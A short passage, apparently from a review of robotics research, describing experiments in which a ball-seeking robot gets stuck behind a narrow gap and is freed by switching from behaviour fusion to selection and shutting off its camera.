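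In another test, the ball lay off to one side behind a narrow gap. The robot failed in all ten runs with fixed weights, but in only two of ten when a new component gradually increased the ball's pull. When the gap was too narrow to pass, the robot moved back and forth in front of it in every run, even with this component. Scheutz and Andronache then added a component that detected the lack of progress, changed from fusion to selection and shut off the camera until the robot had moved around the obstacle. This worked in all ten runs. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because shutting off the camera also removed the ball's pull, which might have been enough to free the robot. They didn't test a robot that always used selection. Mengers and Brock's robot later escaped similar traps by changing priorities and exploring within a single scheme, so switching between selection and fusion may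 not be necessary.
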